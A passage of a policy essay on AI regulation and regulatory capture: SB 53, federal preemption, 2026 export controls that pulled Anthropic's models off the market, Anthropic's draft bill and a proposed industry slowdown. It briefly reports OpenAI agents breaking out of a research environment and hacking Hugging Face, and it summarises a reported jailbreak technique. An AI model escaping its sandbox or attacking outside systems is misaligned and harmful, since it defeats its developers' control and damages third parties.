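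As with SB 1047, most of the companies that would supposedly benefit from SB 53 as a barrier to entry opposed it or kept quiet. OpenAI and Microsoft belonged to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed the bill outright. OpenAI did not say it could "live with" the bill until after it had passed.

### Whether the duties will spread

A critic can accept all this and still expect small companies to bear compliance costs eventually, either because legislators extend the law to them or because large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

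The text of SB 53 gives some support to the first worry. In it, the legislature declared that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules themselves and developers to publish more detail about their tests.

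The thresholds will also cover more companies over time without a new vote. The compute threshold does not depend on what the computing costs, so more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so at 3 percent inflation a year, it would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

Legislators have made this harder, though. Earlier drafts let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. The final version allows the department only to advise, and directs it to keep the heavier duties for "well-resourced" developers. So far the revenue threshold has risen, from $100 million to $500 million during the drafting of SB 53, and New York then copied the higher figure. The duties have grown too, since Illinois required audits ten months after California dropped them in September 2025. This record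 suggests that new rules will fall mainly on large developers.

The worry that customers will demand safety frameworks from small companies is harder to dismiss, because it requires no change in the law. A bank that has read Anthropic's framework may ask a ten-person supplier for one too. Software start-ups already pay for security audits that no law requires, because big customers will not sign a contract without them. But a start-up that builds on someone else's model can usually send the bank the developer's published report, which SB 53 makes easier to obtain. The bank may have good reasons to ask for more. Start-ups that train their own models below the law's threshold are the most exposed, though they would face a buyer's questionnaire rather than a fine.

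### Who pays for the argument

Krishnan's phrase "AI safety industrial complex" echoed earlier criticism of how AI safety advocacy was funded. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI policy staff through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network steered officials towards worrying about distant catastrophes and supporting licensing rules that would favour the leading laboratories.

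Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had ties to those laboratories. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

These ties are closer than the ones Howard had complained about, and a legislator deserves to know who pays the person drafting a memo on AI. Paying for a fellow is also a plausible route to influence, since the fellow helps decide what information a senator sees. But Horizon's director said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, and Congress passed no licensing law that the fellows could have captured. Both sides also paid for fellows. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia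 were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

Sacks's own interests also drew scrutiny. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether it was hypocritical for him to talk of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from Silicon Valley money. The New York Times reported that November that he still held stakes in hundreds of technology companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. 404 Media wrote that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that talk of danger was self-serving, but that the argument would be "far more compelling" from someone else.

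The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It wanted a single national framework instead of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a hostile survey of the industry's lobbying, adds that Meta was reportedly putting tens of millions of dollars into political groups of its own.

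Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports transparency rules for frontier models and export controls on chips, and it opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger protections.

Anthropic's gift makes it harder to call the company a disinterested adviser, because it was now paying to elect people who wanted rules it had helped to design. But Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025 alone, about six times as much. If large political spending by AI companies and their investors is a warning sign of capture, most of the early money supported fewer state rules, which would suggest corrosive capture, where industry weakens regulation.

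### What incumbents gain from preemption

The White House argued in 2025 that 50 states with 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Differing state rules can be a serious problem for small companies. Suppose it costs $40,000 to study one state's AI law and adapt a product to it. Doing that in every state would cost $2 million, a fixed cost that would be negligible for a very large company but would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales. A start-up selling hiring software could gain a good deal from a single national rule.

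The argument is much weaker for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. They share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty largely complies with all three. Their heavier duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so preempting these laws would mainly save money for incumbents and do little for the start-ups Sacks spoke for.

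Preemption can also reduce the number of legislatures in which companies have to defeat a bill. While states are free to act, an industry that defeats a bill in Sacramento may face a similar one in Albany or Springfield. If only Congress can act, blocking a bill there leaves no rule at all. The ten-year moratorium would have had this effect because it suspended state laws without putting a federal law in their place. Federal banking regulators did something similar when they overrode state mortgage laws in the years before the financial crisis.

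After the moratorium failed, its supporters tried again in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to act. A draft federal bill in 2026 again included preemption.

Preemption does not have to weaken the rules. SB 53 itself overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk and lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. Congress could also set a national minimum and leave states free to add to it.

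A federal standard that states could not exceed would suit incumbents better, and Anthropic could benefit too. The company has long said it prefers a federal standard, and it published a proposal for one in 2025. If Congress enacted that proposal and barred states from going further, the law would mostly require Anthropic to do what it already does, and states could no longer add an audit requirement, as Illinois did. That law would support Sacks's charge of capture better than SB 53 does, although his own side's demand for preemption would have helped produce it.

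## Federal control over model releases in 2026

While the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, it began deciding when leading companies could release their models, a job Congress had not given to any agency. For nearly four weeks in June and July 2026, federal officials forced two Anthropic models off the market or held back a new OpenAI model. This was the closest the United States has come to licensing AI models. The administration had attacked licensing, and its controls first hit Anthropic, which David Sacks had accused of using fear to bring about regulation.

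### From a voluntary order to an export ban

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help a hospital patch its systems or help a criminal break into them. The White House intervened in the model's release without any specific legal power to do so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing risked worsening its already poor relationship with the administration.

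President Trump planned to sign an executive order on such models in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The draft allowed for a government review of up to 90 days. Sacks had left his White House post in March, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that he helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened to 30 days.

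Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Developers would also help choose those partners. The order said that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

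Many press reports described a 30-day wait before the public got a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order mentions only partners at that stage and sets no limit on how long they may have exclusive access to the model.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5, the company's newest public model, and Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

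Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. This is the accused company's account, but the government published no technical case to compare it with. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

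On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with tighter safeguards, which switched users to a weaker model more often.

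OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June too, but only for about 20 companies. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the launch at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer. The administration gave the go-ahead on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

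| | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Export-control directive | Request |
| When it acted | After the public launch | Before the public launch |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | No customers | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |

### Whether this was licensing

Several analysts thought the federal government was in effect licensing AI models. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 convinced him it was not, and his conclusion is the title of Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had said when Trump signed the order that its voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing regime. He added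 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Adam Conner wrote it and made the same charge in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), so the two articles count as one opinion. The libertarian Cato Institute provides better support because it agrees with the left-leaning Center for American Progress on little else. Its *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

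The description fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. OpenAI waited for officials to approve GPT-5.6, as it would have done under a licensing law. The Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic had released Fable 5, as it would under a power to block.

Strictly speaking, though, Anthropic was the company that needed a licence. The letter that ended the controls said a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff. The directive did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so a company that could verify every customer's nationality might have kept offering the models in the United States.

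Just Security explains that the June order could not have created a general licence because a president needs a statute to do that, and the order cites none. It predicted that courts would strike down any permitting scheme without one. The Commerce Department avoided that obstacle by using its existing power over exports. The Center for American Progress calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order, but it contradicted the order's promise more than its text. The clause disclaiming licensing limits only what its own section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A court might still have found that export law does not allow the government to take a chatbot off the domestic market, but Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the question open.

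No directive bound OpenAI, but the Center for American Progress argues that what had happened to Anthropic served as an implicit threat. This is plausible, since the two events were two weeks apart. But OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and had half expected to stagger its release, so the threat probably explains only part of the delay.

### The secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later in August, it previewed the framework to a select group of technology companies. Officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their conversations, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

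Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and soon sued for it. In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, as Gary Marcus, a witness at the 2023 Senate hearing, reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it withheld all of another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

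More than two dozen groups had asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. The signatories included Public Citizen, which usually wants more regulation, and the R Street Institute, which usually wants less and had compared AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Yandle's theory.

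The letter makes a version of the effect claim. A company that has read the framework can prepare for the review while still training a model and can give customers a realistic launch date, but a challenger that hasn't read it has to guess. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, which helps a little. Small firms whose models are far from the frontier lose nothing directly, so the disadvantage falls mainly on mid-sized challengers, as it does with badly designed thresholds.

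National security can justify some of the secrecy, but probably not all of it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export rules on encryption, for which the government published how long a key had to be before the rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly say which abilities trigger a review without publishing the test.

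### Who gained

Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 for 19 days, which gave its main rival, OpenAI, a chance to win customers. Anthropic had a similar chance for eight days in July, when customers could buy Fable 5 but most were still waiting for GPT-5.6. Nobody has shown that either company won lasting business from this.

Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Amazon sells its own models, so concerns that a competitor raised privately seem to have helped take a product off the market. But Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and earns money by offering Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. It therefore had a lot to lose, and an honest worry about security is at least as likely as a commercial motive.

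Foreign developers may have gained more. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could let Chinese companies win in foreign markets. A European bank that lost access to Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to want a supplier whose service the US government could not cut off.

Open-weight models have the same attraction, since a customer who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the Commerce Department tells the developer. But open-weight developers are still subject to government control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work on such models if officials apply them at the right points. Because officials cannot recall a published model, they have a stronger reason to stop its release, and open-weight developers had little part in discussions of how that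 might work.

The approved customers benefited most clearly. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 nearly two weeks before everyone else, and by August roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models under unpublished criteria, according to De Mooy. A software company on the list could find and fix flaws, or build products, while its competitors waited. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to position themselves as trusted partners. Large companies are much better placed to follow that advice.

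### What the episode shows about capture

The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, which industry figures wanted, is the best evidence of industry influence. The cut would count as corrosive capture if the longer review had served the public better, but that is not obvious. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary that mocks the order's denial of licensing, says the cut was probably good because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

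The framework has other features that make capture likely. The order directed agencies to design it "with AI developers" and mentioned no other outside group. One of the agencies in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. Officials who lack expertise will rely on the companies they are reviewing for it.

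Just Security expected the leading firms to welcome the arrangement, since a partnership with the White House would make them look responsible while "guarding the door" against competitors. But once the restrictions began, both companies objected. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry missed Biden-style regulation, which had required reports but not approval. These reactions make it hard to believe that the firms had captured the process.

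OpenAI and Anthropic supported some controls. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, a year after Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Companies that dislike leaving decisions to officials' discretion may still hope to shape the law that replaces it.

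Anthropic's announcement about Mythos helped bring about federal control, as Sacks might have predicted, but that control then took away Anthropic's best products. The outcome is weak evidence of what Anthropic had hoped for, but it shows that a company may have little control over how officials use its warnings.

### Favouritism as a rival danger

In 2026 the danger that officials would use their power to reward some companies and punish others looked at least as serious as the danger of capture. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of power. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, some observers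 suspected revenge, which the administration's allies denied.

The limits on GPT-5.6 make it less likely that revenge was the whole explanation, but the government did treat the two companies differently. Anthropic got a legal directive and lost its customers overnight, while OpenAI got a request. The difference might reflect the feud, or only the fact that Anthropic had launched its model after officials asked it to wait. Without a written standard, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was honest or vindictive.

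The Center for American Progress imagines worse cases, in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats, or holds back one model while approving another from a company in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has reported anything like this, but under a secret framework people might not find out if it happened.

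Londoño opposes licensing and expects a formal licensing agency to suffer from capture and political pressure. He still thinks the informal system is worse, because an agency acting under a statute has to publish its reasons, hear criticism and allow appeals. That comparison is fair for any single decision, but it leaves out how long each kind of control lasts. The Civil Aeronautics Board used its statutory authority to keep new trunk airlines out for decades, whereas the Commerce Department dropped its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. A captured licensing agency could do more harm over time, even if each of its decisions were easier to challenge.

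Informal control also changes what a company has to spend money on. A start-up can improve its chances under a published test by making its model safer, but if officials decide case by case, it may do better to hire someone who knows them. Altman had meetings with the White House in early June and spoke with Trump at a gathering of world leaders and AI executives on 17 June. OpenAI still faced a delay, but a start-up would struggle to get the same access.

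De Mooy's remedies would help against both dangers. She wants published thresholds, a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model, written reasons and a right of appeal. Outsiders could then see if a company was getting special treatment, whether the company had lobbied for it or officials had offered it unasked. By contrast, keeping regulators away from the industry and letting them use their own judgment makes them harder to capture but gives them more freedom to punish a company they dislike.

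## Anthropic's 2026 proposals for testing, blocking and slowing down

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Two days later, an export directive took Anthropic's newest models off the market. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together, and in October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress.

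Each proposal drew a different complaint. David Sacks said Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through strict rules, while safety advocates thought the draft bill was much too weak. Companies wanted an antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the exemption as "moat-digging".

### The June testing framework

Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure. Amodei defends that choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. After Mythos showed how well a model could find security flaws, he thought it was time for "more serious and binding regulation".

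Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the model's deployment if it judged the risks unacceptable. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

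Amodei compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. That comparison suggests a licence, while the proposal listed only the weaker power to block. But if developers had to wait for the test results before releasing anything, the effect on a newcomer would be almost the same.

Critics who opposed disclosure laws as a first step towards control can find support in this essay. Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had backed such laws partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future". He also expected that AI might need still tougher rules if it came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. So the critics were right that Anthropic saw disclosure as an early stage. Whether the later rules would amount to capture depends on whom they would serve, and Congress would have to vote for them separately.

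Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted on the day of publication that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

### The August exchange

The accusation came up again in August on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had told him Amodei had boasted that Anthropic might become "the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide with the US government who could use the most powerful AI. Fortune reported that Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. The story was hearsay, and even if it were true, it would not show that Anthropic wanted a law to help it win the market.

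Sacks's more substantial objection to the policy was that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval, and that China would not impose the same delay on its own companies.

The comparison to a motor vehicle office is misleading because such an office serves thousands of people, while only a few companies train frontier models. But an agency with few qualified staff can still be slow to get through a short queue.

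Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which large chains can probably meet more easily. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but the example is less relevant to an industry in which a competitor may need a billion dollars before it has anything to test.

Amodei replied to Baker on X, rejecting the "Silicon Valley shorthand" in which regulation always means capture. He said Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. As examples, he pointed to the exemptions in California's bills and to Anthropic's preference for testing frontier models more strictly than models behind the frontier. He also argued that fair procedures spread power, and that a court protects vulnerable people better than a mob does, even if it may seem stuffy and elitist.

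The federal government's improvised controls that summer are a good argument for fair procedures, but a procedure can favour the companies that help write it. In the same post, Amodei supported the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis had proposed.

### What the exemptions do for challengers

Amodei again slightly overstated SB 53's exemption for small companies, but his reply is right about companies well behind the frontier. A company seeking a barrier to entry would not ask for a demanding test for the leader and an easy one for a company a year behind, because the follower would gain time and save money.

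It works less well for a challenger that is about to catch up, because the challenger loses its exemption just as it becomes a threat. If the demanding test took 60 days, Anthropic would take in almost $11 billion from its existing models while it waited, at its August revenue rate of $65 billion a year. A start-up whose first frontier model was its only product would earn nothing. If it spent $100 million a month on staff and computing, the wait would cost it $200 million.

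A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by setting the maximum review period that De Mooy proposed, or by putting a company's first frontier model at the front of the queue. It could also let developers submit early versions, so that most of the testing would be done by the time training finished. An exemption for small companies would not help a challenger that has outgrown it.

The effect claim has the most force for open-weight developers. Amodei said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks, and he supported the administration's reported plan to test them as they neared the frontier. But a careful tester would have to judge such a model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. An open model could then fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. That may be good for public safety, but it would remove some of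 the leading companies' cheapest competitors.

### The draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) described its main terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

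Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and it would have to prove the danger to get one. Independent evaluators would register with the department, check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The draft was weaker than the June framework in two important ways. In June Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block a model, but the draft only let it ask a judge to do so. Under the June framework, private evaluators would have needed government authorisation and inspection, and would have applied "certain standards". Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves.

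Hashim compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required | Required |
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Evaluators who meet set standards and have a licence |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Easier, according to Hashim |
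| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, but not child safety laws | Mostly the same |
| States' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | Not expressly removed |
| Company security, escaped models and automated research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than developers, an approach The Conversation suggested after the 2023 Senate hearing. Officials would therefore gain no direct power to refuse a start-up's model.

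### Why safety advocates objected

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audit at the lowest price. The rule about fees would not prevent this, because an evaluator that failed a model would keep that year's payment, but the laboratory could hire someone else the next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of those ratings were far too generous.

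The court procedure also favoured the developer. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the campaign group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. He said it made him "viscerally angry". A judge would hear about the danger anyway, since Commerce would have to prove it, but the wording would still give the developer's lawyers an advantage.

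The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties came from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophes that a company's safety plan must discuss. A high threshold in that law only lets the plan leave out smaller dangers. In Anthropic's draft, the same thresholds limited when the government could intervene. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face without injuring anyone or doing much economic damage. To block a model after an incident like that, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was imminent.

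Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would have done much the same, but Anthropic's draft did not allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. This arrangement would greatly benefit a company that preferred its own current practices to anything stricter.

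### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces with replies. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the June ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law.

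He conceded the most on preemption. Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He defended the courts' role in blocking because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody could ever use that power. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

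Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Workplace safety law already allows something similar, since a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Combining the two approaches would answer both worries, because officials could suspend a model for a few days and the suspension would end unless a court extended it.

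Cimino added that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the Commerce Department could repeat its June action against Fable 5, and the court procedure would protect Anthropic less than it seemed to. But Stanciuc reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, so the wording might have led to a lawsuit over whether the department still had that power.

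Anthropic asked for less in private than it had in public, which is probably the best evidence of attempted corrosive capture in the company's record. Fear of political abuse is an innocent explanation for part of the difference, but it does not explain why evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim thought the draft came from a company that a capricious government had targeted and that now wanted to protect itself. After losing 19 days of sales in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved.

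The draft also fits badly with Sacks's accusation. Almost anyone could afford a lenient audit from a self-certified evaluator, and a challenger would have welcomed the limits on blocking as much as Anthropic did.

Amodei later moved closer to the draft's critics. In his essay of 30 November, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also said that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This could be a return to Anthropic's real view or a retreat after the leak. Anthropic's next draft would be better evidence than either essay.

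### A joint slowdown

By August, an open letter from employees of frontier laboratories, "Pacing the Frontier", had proposed slowing the development of the most capable models. Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

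He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its practices from the inside. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

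The first step is monitoring. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at a laboratory might have nobody with the power to act to whom they could report it.

The second step led to the accusation of a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the essay. A suspicious regulator will pay attention when the heads of three rival companies favour competing less intensely.

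Amodei's accounts of who would gain from pacing are hard to reconcile. In August he wrote that it would hurt the leading laboratories' business interests and help challengers, because it would bind only the very best models. In September he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both can be true if he meant that the leaders would lose ground to smaller companies but not to each other. Even so, the second statement implies that the leaders could bear the commercial effects of slowing down if they did it together.

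A cap on how fast the frontier can advance helps a challenger catch up but makes it harder to build a lead afterwards. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale of ability and improves by 30 points a year, while a challenger's scores 60 and improves by 40. Without a cap, the challenger draws level after four years and then pulls ahead. If nobody may push the frontier up by more than 10 points a year, the leader reaches 120 after two years, and the challenger has caught up by then. But it can never pull ahead by more than the limit allows, however good its researchers are.

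### Why an agreed slowdown resembles a cartel

In an ordinary cartel, rivals agree to produce less so they can charge more. AI companies compete largely by releasing better models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly also limits what customers get.

Suppose two companies each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model this year. If both go ahead, neither gains customers, because their improvements cancel out. If both wait, each keeps its $5 billion for another year while customers go on paying for the older models. Neither will wait alone, because the other would take its customers.

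Safety advocates describe the race between laboratories in the same way. Each company might like more time to test its models but fears being the only one to stop. An agreement that solves the safety problem would therefore also save the companies money, and observers cannot tell from the agreement alone which purpose it serves. Like a cartel, it also needs protection from competitors that haven't joined. If Chinese developers keep going, they can take customers from the companies that have slowed down. Amodei's answer was to restrict China's access to chips, which would help the agreement hold whether its purpose was safety or profit.

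American courts have been unsympathetic to rivals who argue that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason to doubt that judges or agencies may excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds.

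The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked unnamed antitrust experts about a slowdown. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The most common answer was that existing law could deal with honest cooperation but official guidance would help. The Justice Department can, for example, state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

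That room is probably greatest for sharing test methods or jailbreak warnings, which leave each company free to release what it likes, and smallest for an agreement to delay a product, which is the part that would slow frontier AI development.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

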